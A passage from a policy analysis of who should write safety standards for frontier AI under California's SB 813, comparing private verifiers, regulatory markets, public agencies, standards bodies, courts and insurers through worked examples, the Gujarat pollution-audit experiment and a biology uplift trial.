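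A legal shield makes the contents of the standard matter more. The committee's staff feared that certified developers would have little economic reason to look for dangers that the standard did not cover. Companies using a certified system would even have had a reason not to look, because only intentional misconduct could defeat the defence and ignorance would help them show that any misconduct was unintentional. The staff thought SB 813 set a ceiling on safety, whereas SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have set a floor. Weil, writing in July 2026, makes a similar point about the shield, although he wrongly believed that SB 813 had failed. The signed Act has no shield, so developers keep their ordinary reasons to guard against dangers that an IVO's standard leaves out.

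Trade associations worried about the opposite bias. TechNet feared that MROs would give industry too little voice and take an "overly academic" approach to safety. This is some evidence against the suspicion that SB 813 was a gift to the industry, though the supporters' open letter expected an MRO's members to include industry leaders. TechNet's concern does not answer the objection about how verifiers would behave once they had been designated and needed clients.

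### A worked example with two verifiers

Suppose ten developers each need one audit a year, and two verifiers each charge $1 million per audit. An audit costs the verifier $600,000, so each client brings in $400,000 in profit. Both verifiers start with the same test, and each has five clients and makes a profit of $2 million a year.

One verifier, Strict, adopts a harder test. Passing it costs the best-prepared developer an extra $100,000 in safeguards and delays, the next $200,000, and so on up to $1 million for the tenth. The other, Lenient, keeps its existing test. If customers, insurers and courts treat the two certificates alike, no developer has a commercial reason to pay the extra. All ten go to Lenient, which makes $4 million while Strict makes nothing.

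Strict can win back its half of the market by returning to the old test. If it instead makes its test slightly easier than Lenient's, it will take all ten clients. Lenient then has the same reason to make its own test easier. The race ends when the state refuses to designate one of them, or when the certificate is so weak that nobody will pay for it.

A reputation for strictness can reverse this, provided somebody rewards developers for passing the harder test. Let *V* be the extra value of Strict's certificate to a developer, perhaps from lower insurance premiums or contracts it would not otherwise win. Each developer chooses Strict if *V* exceeds its own extra cost of passing.

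| Extra value of Strict's certificate (*V*) | Strict's clients | Lenient's clients | Strict's profit | Lenient's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 10 | $0 | $4.0 million |
| $250,000 | 2 | 8 | $0.8 million | $3.2 million |
| $550,000 | 5 | 5 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| $850,000 | 8 | 2 | $3.2 million | $0.8 million |

Strict gains from its harder test once it has a sixth client, which happens when *V* exceeds $600,000. If the harder test also costs Strict $100,000 more per client, its profit per client drops to $300,000 and it needs seven clients to beat its original $2 million. *V* then has to exceed $700,000. Raising the fee by $100,000 to cover the cost would not lower that threshold, because the higher fee would deter some developers.

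A modest reward keeps Strict in business but may do little good. When *V* is $250,000, Strict's two clients are the developers that were already best prepared for its test, and the firms that most needed a hard test go to Lenient.

The figures are invented, so they cannot show which outcome is more likely for AI. Forestry and fisheries offer real cases of rival certification schemes. The example does show that the race depends on *V*, which the law strongly affects. The March 2025 version of SB 813 gave every certified developer the same defence in court, whichever MRO had certified it, so that defence would have added nothing to the value of a stricter certificate. Under the signed Act, a court can give more weight to a demanding audit than to an easy one, which might reward strictness if judges and juries can tell the difference.

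Customers could also supply the reward. Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private body that tests electrical and other products. Manufacturers pay for its mark, and buyers trust it. Weil replies that these buyers care about safety because a faulty appliance is most likely to hurt the person who bought it. Much of the danger from advanced AI falls on others, such as a company that suffers a cyberattack by a model it has never used. The contrast is not absolute, since a faulty heater can also burn down the neighbours' house, but it is a good reason to expect buyers of AI to pay less for strictness than buyers of heaters do. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that someone with money at stake would want an accurate assessment.

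The state could also restrain verifiers by revoking the licences of lenient ones. Weil doubts this would work, because a public body with enough expertise to second-guess verifiers could do much of their job itself. That objection goes too far, because repeating a sample of someone else's tests can take far less expertise than designing them. An experiment in India shows how much such checks can contribute.

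### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. The board already recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Supporters of IVOs rely on similar powers to license verifiers and remove bad ones.

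The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and ran for two years. The researchers chose 233 factories at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than proper measurement would usually have cost.
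- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges measured the same factories and found 59% over the limit. Auditors put 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range that held only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

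The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining the new system.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. This result is less certain than the one on reporting. The estimated drop shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

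The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. For example, repeat measurements alone would have been a weak deterrent while factories could still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business.

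The auditors in Gujarat judged factories against standards they did not write. The government had set the limit for particles at 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so an auditor who wanted to please a factory above that limit had to misreport. The researchers ruled out another possible explanation for the cluster of readings just below the limit, that the authorities had set it to suit industry, because the true readings, measured by the colleges, did not cluster there.

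An auditor that could write the standard would have found it easier to raise the limit to 300 milligrams and report every reading truthfully. It would have earned the bonus for accuracy, because the engineering colleges would have confirmed its measurements. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors skew their verdicts in favor of clients who choose and pay them, but it does not test whether competing verifiers lower their standards.

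Credit ratings are a closer parallel, because rating agencies devise their own methods. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. That supports the suspicion that money influences ratings, although a favourable rating might come from a lenient method or from lenient application of a sound one.

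The Gujarat effect may be larger or smaller in AI, and the researchers warned against assuming that it applies in other sectors. In Gujarat, more than thirty audit firms competed for hundreds of mostly small textile factories. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so a verifier could depend on one of them for much of its income, which would make the pressure worse. But journalists and rival researchers are likely to examine a verdict on a well-known AI model far more closely than anyone examined a textile factory's audit.

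### Answering one charge without the other

If a state adopted the Gujarat reforms for AI, it would assign verifiers at random, pay them from a common pool and repeat some of their tests. A verifier could no longer win clients by lowering its standard, so the second charge would lose most of its force. The accountability charge would be just as strong, because private people would still decide how much risk was acceptable. They would be independent of their clients but no more answerable to voters. They might even set a threshold so strict that it blocked useful biological research, and voters would have no more control over that mistake than over a lenient one.

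Random assignment would also work badly if every verifier used its own standard. In Gujarat, it determined who measured a factory's pollution but did not change the legal limits. If IVOs wrote different standards, two identical AI systems could get different results because they were assigned to different verifiers. Fair random assignment needs a common standard, which cannot be left to one verifier to write.

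A state could instead answer the accountability charge by writing the standard itself, as California would have done under the June 2026 version of SB 813. If the public had a real say in the commission's work, most of that charge would no longer apply. Verifiers would also be unable to compete by offering weaker standards. But developers would still have chosen and paid them, and the Gujarat auditors misreported compliance with limits that the government had set. The second charge would therefore still apply to verifiers' verdicts, and the state would still need to change who hired the verifiers or check their work.

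Having public bodies write the standards therefore answers more of the objections to verifiers than changing how verifiers are paid. Anyone who wants verifiers to keep writing standards has to show that voters can keep enough control by setting the goals.

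## The case for private standard-writing under public goals

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark try to show how voters could keep that control through regulatory markets, in which government sets the goals and competing private verifiers work out how to reach them. The verifiers would write and enforce rules as well as check compliance, so Hadfield and Clark call them "private regulators." Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate.

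### How a regulatory market would work

The scheme has five steps:

1. Government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several verifiers, each of which must show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. It requires every developer in the field to hire a licensed verifier. Developers can choose which one, and can switch later.
4. The verifier writes requirements for its clients, monitors them and penalises violations.
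5. Government audits the results, and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a verifier that falls short.

Suppose the government allows self-driving cars two crashes per million miles. One verifier might collect data from its clients' cars and use machine learning to detect risky driving. Another might test every software update on a track. The government would count the crashes of the cars each verifier covered, without having to judge either method, and could revoke a verifier's licence if those cars crashed too often.

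Developers would choose between verifiers on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark say that verifiers would not compete on how well they protect the public, because each would have to achieve the same outcome to stay in business. This would prevent a race to the bottom, provided the government can measure the outcome.

The scheme is meant to solve two problems. One is what Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit, meaning that AI laws rarely tell engineers what a system has to do. Canada's toy rules specify how quickly a flame may travel along a doll's fabric, whereas Western AI laws tend to ask for "fair" or "robust" systems without giving figures. Filling the gap takes research, and they doubt that public agencies can do enough of it. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2019) pointed out that Google's parent company spent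 $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while America's National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. They want a market that draws private money and talent into regulation too.

The other problem is the democratic deficit. Governments have mostly expected the missing detail to come from private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of national standards bodies. Most of the experts on ISO's committees work for companies that will use the standards, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

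Hadfield and Clark do not think that making standards committees more open would be enough. ISO, for example, has published a report on bias in AI that offers statistical measures of unfair treatment. Elsewhere in the economy, regulators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination, and they ultimately answer to the public. An engineer can calculate how often a hiring system rejects women and men, but has no special authority to decide which differences are unjustified. Hadfield and Clark agree with the critics of private standard-writing on this point.

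### How public goals could restore accountability

Hadfield and Clark differ from those critics over the remedy. They think a private body can legitimately write the detailed rules if an accountable government has chosen the outcome and checks whether the rules achieve it. In their 2019 version, this government role separates a regulatory market from self-regulation, in which the industry decides what its rules should achieve.

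Control over outcomes could give voters considerable power. If they thought self-driving cars crashed too often, they could press the government to halve the crash limit, and every verifier would have to meet the new figure. Voters could do this without understanding any verifier's tests. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would not have given the Attorney General this power, because it let the Attorney General accept or refuse each verifier's plan but not change it.

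Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a field with only two or three developers may be too small to support several verifiers, which is a serious difficulty for the most advanced AI. They also note that verifiers might collude with one another or help their clients cheat on the government's goals. Government would therefore need its own technical experts and a steady budget, although overseeing five or ten verifiers should be easier than overseeing a thousand companies. Rival verifiers would also have a reason to report cheating.

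They give two examples of what happens when oversight is weak. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government supervision and were protected from liability for their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and government inspectors repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate before two 737 MAX airliners crashed. Under regulatory markets, an independent body would do the certifying instead of Boeing, but the government would not be required to fund its own inspectors.

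Hadfield and Clark also worry that legislators might respond to a disaster by dictating detailed rules, which would undermine the verifiers' authority. A critic could reasonably see that intervention as voters regaining control. If verifiers need protection from elected politicians to work well, the scheme has to give up some accountability to get their expertise.

### Private governance and the argument from speed

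Some of the proposals behind SB 813 gave government a smaller role. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, drew on regulatory markets but made them voluntary. Under his plan, a public commission would license several private bodies, which would write safety standards and audit developers every year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that others caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

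Under Ball's proposal, the commission would judge applicants on their technical ability and would not have broad power to make rules. The private bodies would aim to prevent physical injury and loss of property by holding developers to an "elevated standard of care", but the bodies themselves would decide what that standard required. Lawmakers could set numerical targets later, when they had more data on harms. The plan would therefore at first lack the measurable public goal that Hadfield and Clark rely on.

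Ball's main reason for avoiding a central regulator is political. He expects AI to threaten the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and other well-organised groups, who could lobby a single agency for protection. They might, for instance, persuade it to require a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. Ball argues that legislatures should settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency.

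This is a strong argument against hiding political choices inside an agency, but it applies equally to private bodies that make such choices while writing technical standards. Ball would rely on competition to keep any one interest from controlling all of these bodies. But developers would choose between them, and a person injured by someone's misuse of a model would have no say in which body had certified the model.

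Ball offers a safeguard against lax standards. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid a body known for leniency. He calls revocation a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. Revocation would therefore do little about a standard that was honestly written but somewhat too weak.

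The scholars who backed SB 813 in an April 2025 open letter put more weight on the pace of change. Fathom published the letter, whose 21 signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Hadfield, and the Harvard legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. They argued that nobody could forecast what AI would be able to do or when, which made it hard for traditional agencies to regulate. They said independent experts could revise standards as the technology changed, and would publish them.

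The signers are credible on how quickly AI is changing. Most of them have less authority on whether the public should accept privately written standards, and they disagreed about what other AI policies were needed. Politics may also have helped the bill. According to Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, the more limited AI proposals of 2025 were winning over opponents of a broader 2024 bill.

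Fathom made a similar argument based on speed and expertise, but its account of government's role changed. In an early description of MROs, Fathom said they would answer to "the public's stated policy goals" but listed no step at which government would state those goals.

By 2026 Fathom had moved closer to Hadfield and Clark's position. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* has governments set "outcome-based requirements" before licensing anyone, and a later Fathom article gives government the same task. Giving government this task answers the accountability objection much better than Fathom's earlier version did. California's signed Act does not fit this model, because the state designates IVOs without setting a general safety outcome for their tests.

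Expertise is a weaker argument for private standard-writing than speed. Ball himself accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited able specialists, and he does not see hiring as a problem peculiar to government. Private verifiers also have much to learn. Participants in Fathom's workshop said that typical evaluations try only a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge after hundreds of exchanges with a user. They also said that demand for independent checks was still weak and that the market had not yet developed at scale.

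Tests can become outdated within months, so the need for speed is a good reason to let private experts revise them. The amount of risk the public will accept does not have to change with each new model, so a slower public body could still decide it.

### Whether only technical choices remain

The defence of private standard-writing holds only if, once government has set the outcome, the remaining choices are technical ones that experts can make without deciding how much risk other people bear.

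The division works fairly well when harm is frequent and easy to count. If a government limits the share of fraudulent transactions that banks approve, it can check a random sample from each verifier's clients. A poor method will soon show in the results. The verifier's choice of method affects the banks' costs, but the government's limit still determines how much fraud customers face.

Some outcomes are harder to separate from the method of measuring them. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven verifiers that check whether facial recognition treats demographic groups alike. Three examine the system's training data, three run statistical tests on its results, and one asks panels of people to judge individual cases. A system trained on representative data might still misidentify one group more often than another, so it could pass one verifier's check and fail another's. Hadfield and Clark would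 let each country license only the methods it trusts, which gives part of the choice back to government.

The problem is greatest for rare disasters, because a verifier has to predict the outcome from tests. In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, government would license testing companies whose work justified "high confidence" that terrorists could not use an AI model to become better at producing dangerous toxins. An expert group at the licensing agency would decide what "high confidence" meant.

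A trial on a closely related question shows how much can depend on that phrase. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

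Only four people with AI and five without it completed the three core tasks. Because so few finished, the researchers also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

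Suppose a law says that AI must not substantially help novices to make biological weapons, and treat the models in the trial as a single product. Two verifiers might turn the law into these rules:

- **The significance rule** passes a model unless the trial finds a statistically significant uplift, which requires the whole interval to lie above 1. The model passes, because the interval starts at 0.74.
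- **The ceiling rule** passes a model only if the upper end of the interval is below 2. The model fails, because the interval extends to 2.62.

The researchers' planned comparison of the three core tasks would have produced the same two verdicts. It gave an estimate of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Both verifiers' rules are technically sound and reasonable readings of the law, but they differ over who should bear the uncertainty. Under the significance rule, the public bears the risk until someone proves that the model is dangerous. Under the ceiling rule, the developer must withhold the model until it can show that any uplift is small, and legitimate researchers have to wait.

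With a trial of this precision, the significance rule would have about a 40% chance of passing a model that truly doubled novices' success rate, and the ceiling rule would have about the same chance of failing a model that gave no help. Both figures are rough calculations from the width of the interval.

A bigger trial would reduce both errors, but it would not make the rules agree. If the estimate stayed the same and the trial had four times as many participants, the interval would shrink to roughly 1.02 to 1.91. That assumes the uncertainty comes mainly from the number of people, although some of it actually comes from differences between tasks. The two rules would then swap verdicts:

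| Rule | Trial as run (0.74 to 2.62) | Trial four times as large (about 1.02 to 1.91) |
|---|---|---|
| Significance rule: pass unless the whole interval is above 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Ceiling rule: pass only if the upper end is below 2 | Fail | Pass |

The larger trial would show that the model gave some help but probably did not double the chance of success. Whether to release it would depend on how much help is too much, which the law's word "substantially" does not settle. The significance rule would also give developers a reason to prefer small trials, which seldom find significant effects, while the ceiling rule would encourage them to pay for large ones.

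The choice of participants and tasks can change the verdict too. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. One significant result among many comparisons is weak evidence of danger. But a verifier that could choose the comparison after seeing the data could often get the verdict it wanted.

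The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help novices more. Its results can illustrate the choice between rules but cannot show whether any current model is safe.

### Putting the tolerance for error into law

Defenders can reasonably reply that government can set the tolerance for error along with the outcome. A law or regulation could specify the ceiling rule, and verifiers would compete to run the most accurate and least expensive trials. Public officials would decide who bears the uncertainty, and private experts would still do the work that needs their skill.

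A partial precedent exists in China, where a state-authorised standards body has set numerical safety thresholds for chatbots. According to Hadfield and Clark, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These thresholds limit how often a model may err in the test, but they don't specify how confident the tester must be about its behaviour in general. If a tester asked 500 questions that should be refused, a model that refused only 94% of such questions in the long run would still meet the 95% threshold about one time in five.

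To settle the matter for biological weapons, a government would have to make several decisions:

- whose abilities count, and whether to compare people using AI with people who have the internet or with people who have neither;
- how much uplift is too much;
- how often a test may pass a model above that limit, and how often it may fail a harmless one;
- what happens to a model when the evidence is inconclusive.

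These decisions require some statistical and biological knowledge, though less than designing and running the trial. They also require political courage, because a legislature that permits a test to pass dangerous models one time in forty has published a number that opponents can quote after a disaster. It could avoid admitting that any dangerous models will pass by asking only for "acceptable mitigation of risk". Hadfield and Clark complain that governments are avoiding the hard choices about AI, and their scheme would require governments to make more of those choices explicitly.

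Keeping both kinds of error rare would also be slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to run a trial with 153 people, and published their results about six months after it ended. A trial of 600 people would cost far more, and developers might replace the model before the trial ended. Government could accept weaker evidence to keep up, but it would then have to decide whether the public or the developer should bear the added uncertainty.

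Even a precise tolerance would leave verifiers some influence over the result. Participants in the biology trial had four hours of training in AI use and struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models. More skilled users might have got more help. A verifier that wanted to please its clients could recruit less skilled users or give them less time, and still apply the ceiling rule as written.

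Government would therefore have to set minimum conditions for the trial or have its own experts review the design, as Hadfield and Clark's licensing group could do. California's agency could move toward this by using its criteria for IVOs to require every applicant to state how often its test would pass a model that exceeds the applicant's own limit, and how often it would fail a model within that limit.

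## Other candidates for writing the standards: agencies, standards bodies, courts and insurers

A government that sets error rates and reviews the design of trials already does much of the work of writing a standard. It could do the rest and use private verifiers only as testers. It could also rely on an established standards body, leave the question to the courts, or make insurers pay for the damage. The legitimacy objection to private verifiers matters in practice only if one of these alternatives would do better.

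### Public agencies

In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States regulate the most capable AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to follow the rules he proposes. Third parties would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

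The comparison with the FAA suggests that a public agency would write the standards, but Amodei doesn't specify who would. He would accept testing by either a government agency or private organisations that government authorises and inspects. He also concedes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs.

The more detailed *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), released with the essay, recommends published standards and possibly a licensing system for "evaluators", its name for private verifiers. These would mainly determine who is qualified and independent enough to assess a model. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks and choose the standards they rely on, and an evaluator would publish its own view of the remaining risk.

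The agency could step in if an assessment found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Who decides what is significant depends on which of Anthropic's enforcement options a legislature picks. One option bars the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model gives no significant help with biological weapons, and the agency's scientists disagree. Under that option, the agency could act only if it found another violation, such as an unqualified evaluator or one with too little access to the model. Otherwise, the evaluator's judgment would stand.

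Anthropic offers this option as a safeguard against overreach, and an agency with wide discretion could favour one company over another. But the option would return the central value judgement to a private organisation. Anthropic also says that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluator's job itself, and might eventually replace private evaluators.

Supporters of the federal bill from Obernolte and Trahan say it would give public bodies a larger role. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide what counts as acceptable risk, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. That would answer most of the objection about accountability. The June 2026 discussion draft was less clear about this authority, since it had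 the center develop guidelines and voluntary standards.

An agency might not know enough to write the standards. According to a 2026 Fortune op-ed supporting the FRONTIER Act, most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. If so, private verifiers have the same problem, and both they and an agency would have to hire from developers or depend on what developers tell them.

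### How agencies use private standards

An agency does not have to draft every standard it adopts, and American federal policy discourages it from doing so. In its revised Circular A-119, the White House Office of Management and Budget (2016) asks agencies to minimise their reliance on "government-unique standards" where an existing standard would meet the government's objective. Congress had put the same policy into law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. An agency may still write its own standard if the private ones would conflict with the law or prove impractical, but it must explain why.

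The policy has had a large effect. In fiscal year 2000, according to NIST, federal agencies introduced only 16 government-unique standards and eliminated 537. Those figures are old and cover technical standards of every kind, so they don't show how often private bodies decided how much danger the public would face. NHTSA, for example, set the injury limits in its crash tests itself.

A-119 favours *voluntary consensus standards*, which private bodies write through an open process that balances different interests, allows appeals and seeks general agreement. Defenders of IVOs could cite the policy as proof that private standard-writing is normal in American government. But its preference would not automatically extend to criteria that an IVO drafts for its own clients, because the IVO need not meet any of these requirements.

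A-119 also leaves the choice with the agency, which can adopt part of a private standard and write the rest itself. For example, an agency might adopt a private method for measuring how much a model helps novices make biological weapons, then set the limit on that help itself. The agency would then be using outside expertise while still deciding how much risk to accept.

### Established standards bodies

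TechNet prefers existing standards bodies to new organisations. In its 2025 letter, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced, it named ISO and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI represents the United States at ISO and accredits the American bodies that write standards, but does not write them itself. TechNet said that the California Air Resources Board and the Department of Motor Vehicles had worked successfully through such channels. Both are public agencies, so these examples are better support for an agency that uses private standards than for a standards body acting alone.

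The California Chamber of Commerce had a similar preference, arguing that seven commissioners could not replace the thousands of experts whom standards bodies convene. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those experts are spread over many committees and the commission would have started by evaluating what they had already written. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested a reasonable answer, which was to have working groups draft individual standards and recommend them to the commission, which would adopt them through the state's ordinary rulemaking procedure.

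The Chamber itself says that standards bodies take many years to write standards. That may produce a careful standard, but it gives up the speed that was a main argument for IVOs.

Standards bodies also generally do not pay the experts on their committees, so employers cover their time and travel. Suppose a hypothetical committee takes three years to write a standard, and each member gives it 20 days a year at $800 a day and makes two trips a year at $2,000 each. A seat would cost $20,000 a year, or $60,000 in total. A large AI company could afford several such seats, while a children's charity might struggle to pay for one. So a process that is open to everyone can still attract mostly people whose employers have a commercial interest in the result.

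Reading the finished standard can cost money too, as Hadfield and Clark found. ASTM, an American standards body, lets the public view its standards for free if US regulations use them, but a standard that only insurers or courts rely on may not be free to view.

Standards bodies have their own interest in these arrangements. According to a statement in Design World, OMB took many of ANSI's points into account when it revised A-119, the policy that steers agencies towards private standards. Consulting ANSI was sensible because of its expertise, but its members stood to gain from the policy.

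### Courts

The Consumer Attorneys of California would let judges and juries decide how much weight to give a private standard, and would attach no legal benefit to certification. The association's members earn their living from injury lawsuits, but the argument is a good one, because a private standard could then have influence without its author deciding anyone's rights.

Courts, however, would rule only after someone had been hurt and had sued, so developers would first choose their own precautions without a standard from the courts. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) count this as an advantage, because companies are often best placed to find cost-effective ways of reducing risk, and the threat of liability grows with the danger. It also means that the developer makes the first decision about acceptable risk.

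The court's later decision may also depend on private standards. According to an essay in Noema, current law makes AI developers liable only if they fail to adopt well-established precautions that the injured person can prove would have prevented the harm. In a young industry, the developers themselves will mostly establish those precautions, unless an agency or a verifier does.

American courts can find a company negligent even if it followed its industry's customs. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have picked up weather warnings. Most tug owners did not yet provide such radios. A court could likewise find that every AI developer had neglected an obvious safeguard. But a plaintiff would first have to show an injury and prove its cause, and both may be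 hard when a model's contribution to an attack is one step among many.

Courts do well on procedure because both sides can present evidence and question each other's experts, and the loser can appeal. The injured person, who has no seat at an IVO or on a standards committee, is a party to the case. But other people who bear the same risk take no part, and many lawsuits settle privately without producing a rule that anyone else can use.

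### Insurers

Weil objects to developers hiring their own verifiers and would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims. Insurers would assess each developer, set its premium and make cover conditional on safety measures. An insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money when claims arrived, but a lenient IVO would not, because its income comes from fees.

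Weil cites the early years of Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned and so needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Insurers also built the inspection systems for boilers. To address the pace of AI, Weil notes that commercial policies usually run for a year and that a major change, such as training a much more capable model, would trigger a new assessment.

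An IVO would decide whether a model passes. Under the insurance proposal, an insurer could instead charge more for a dangerous model, so a rich developer might pay the premium and release it anyway. Voters would choose the minimum cover but not the level of risk.

An insurer also has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond the most it can pay. Suppose a developer has a policy with a limit of $2 billion and faces the two risks below:

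| Type of harm | Chance per year | Total damage | Expected damage per year | Insurer's expected payout per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 million | $200,000 |

A safeguard that halved the chance of a serious accident would be worth $5 million a year to both the public and the insurer. One that halved the chance of a catastrophe would be worth $50 million a year to the public but only $100,000 to the insurer. An insurer that wrote its conditions to protect its own money would insist on the first safeguard but might not require the second.

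Weil accepts this limit and would keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. He also replies that many of the same precautions, such as better security against model theft and closer monitoring of AI agents, reduce both kinds of harm. That is plausible for cyberattacks but less convincing for biological weapons, where a safeguard may barely reduce ordinary claims. Developers could share liability for one another's catastrophes, as American nuclear operators do, but even their combined assets might fall far short of the damage.

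Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that insurance initially makes a company less careful because someone else will pay, an effect called moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and pricing more than offset this effect. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and funded safety research, but at other times they have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-checking. Competition can therefore weaken an insurer's standards as well as a verifier's.

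Trout's remedy is a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks that encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual*, which its policyholders own. Developers could not then threaten to leave for a more lenient rival, and because they would share losses, each would want the others to be careful. But AI developers would own the organisation that wrote their safety conditions, which creates a new reason to worry about capture. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

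Insurers may not be ready to write the standards either. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems, Tech Policy Press reports, citing the Financial Times. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says cover in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. If a law required cover and only one or two insurers were willing to sell it, they could decide which developers stayed in business.

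Insurers would also need reliable information. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a system for verifying such claims. CSIS recommends licensing IVOs to help fill this gap for AI. An insurer that relied on an IVO's certificate would still depend on the IVO's standard, although it would have a financial reason to question that standard.

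### How the candidates compare

For catastrophic risks, an agency that uses private test methods but sets the limits itself has the best claim to write the standard. It is the only candidate whose decision voters can change, through the officials they elect, before anyone is hurt. Its weakness is expertise, but it can partly hire or borrow that, while a private body has no similar way to get a mandate from voters. Courts and insurers are more useful as checks on ordinary harms, and they can work alongside the agency. The table compares the candidates for setting a limit on risk.

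| Author | Input: public control | Throughput: fairness and openness | Output: likely results |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVO | Weak: officials choose the IVO but may not control its standard | Varies with the conditions of designation | Quick to revise, but under pressure to please clients |
| Public agency | Strongest: elected officials can replace its leaders or change its powers | Strong if it must consult the public and courts can review its decisions | Can address rare harms in advance if it has enough expertise |
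| Standards body | Weak unless an agency decides whether to adopt the standard | Formal rules on consensus and appeals, but taking part is expensive | Technically strong, often slow |
| Courts | Indirect: legislatures can change liability law, and jurors are citizens | Strong for the two sides, with little voice for others at risk | Useful after provable harm, weak against catastrophes |
| Insurers | Weak beyond the minimum cover that government sets | Weak unless the law makes them disclose their assessments | Promising for insurable losses, poor for catastrophes |

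## Whether public comment can check privately drafted standards

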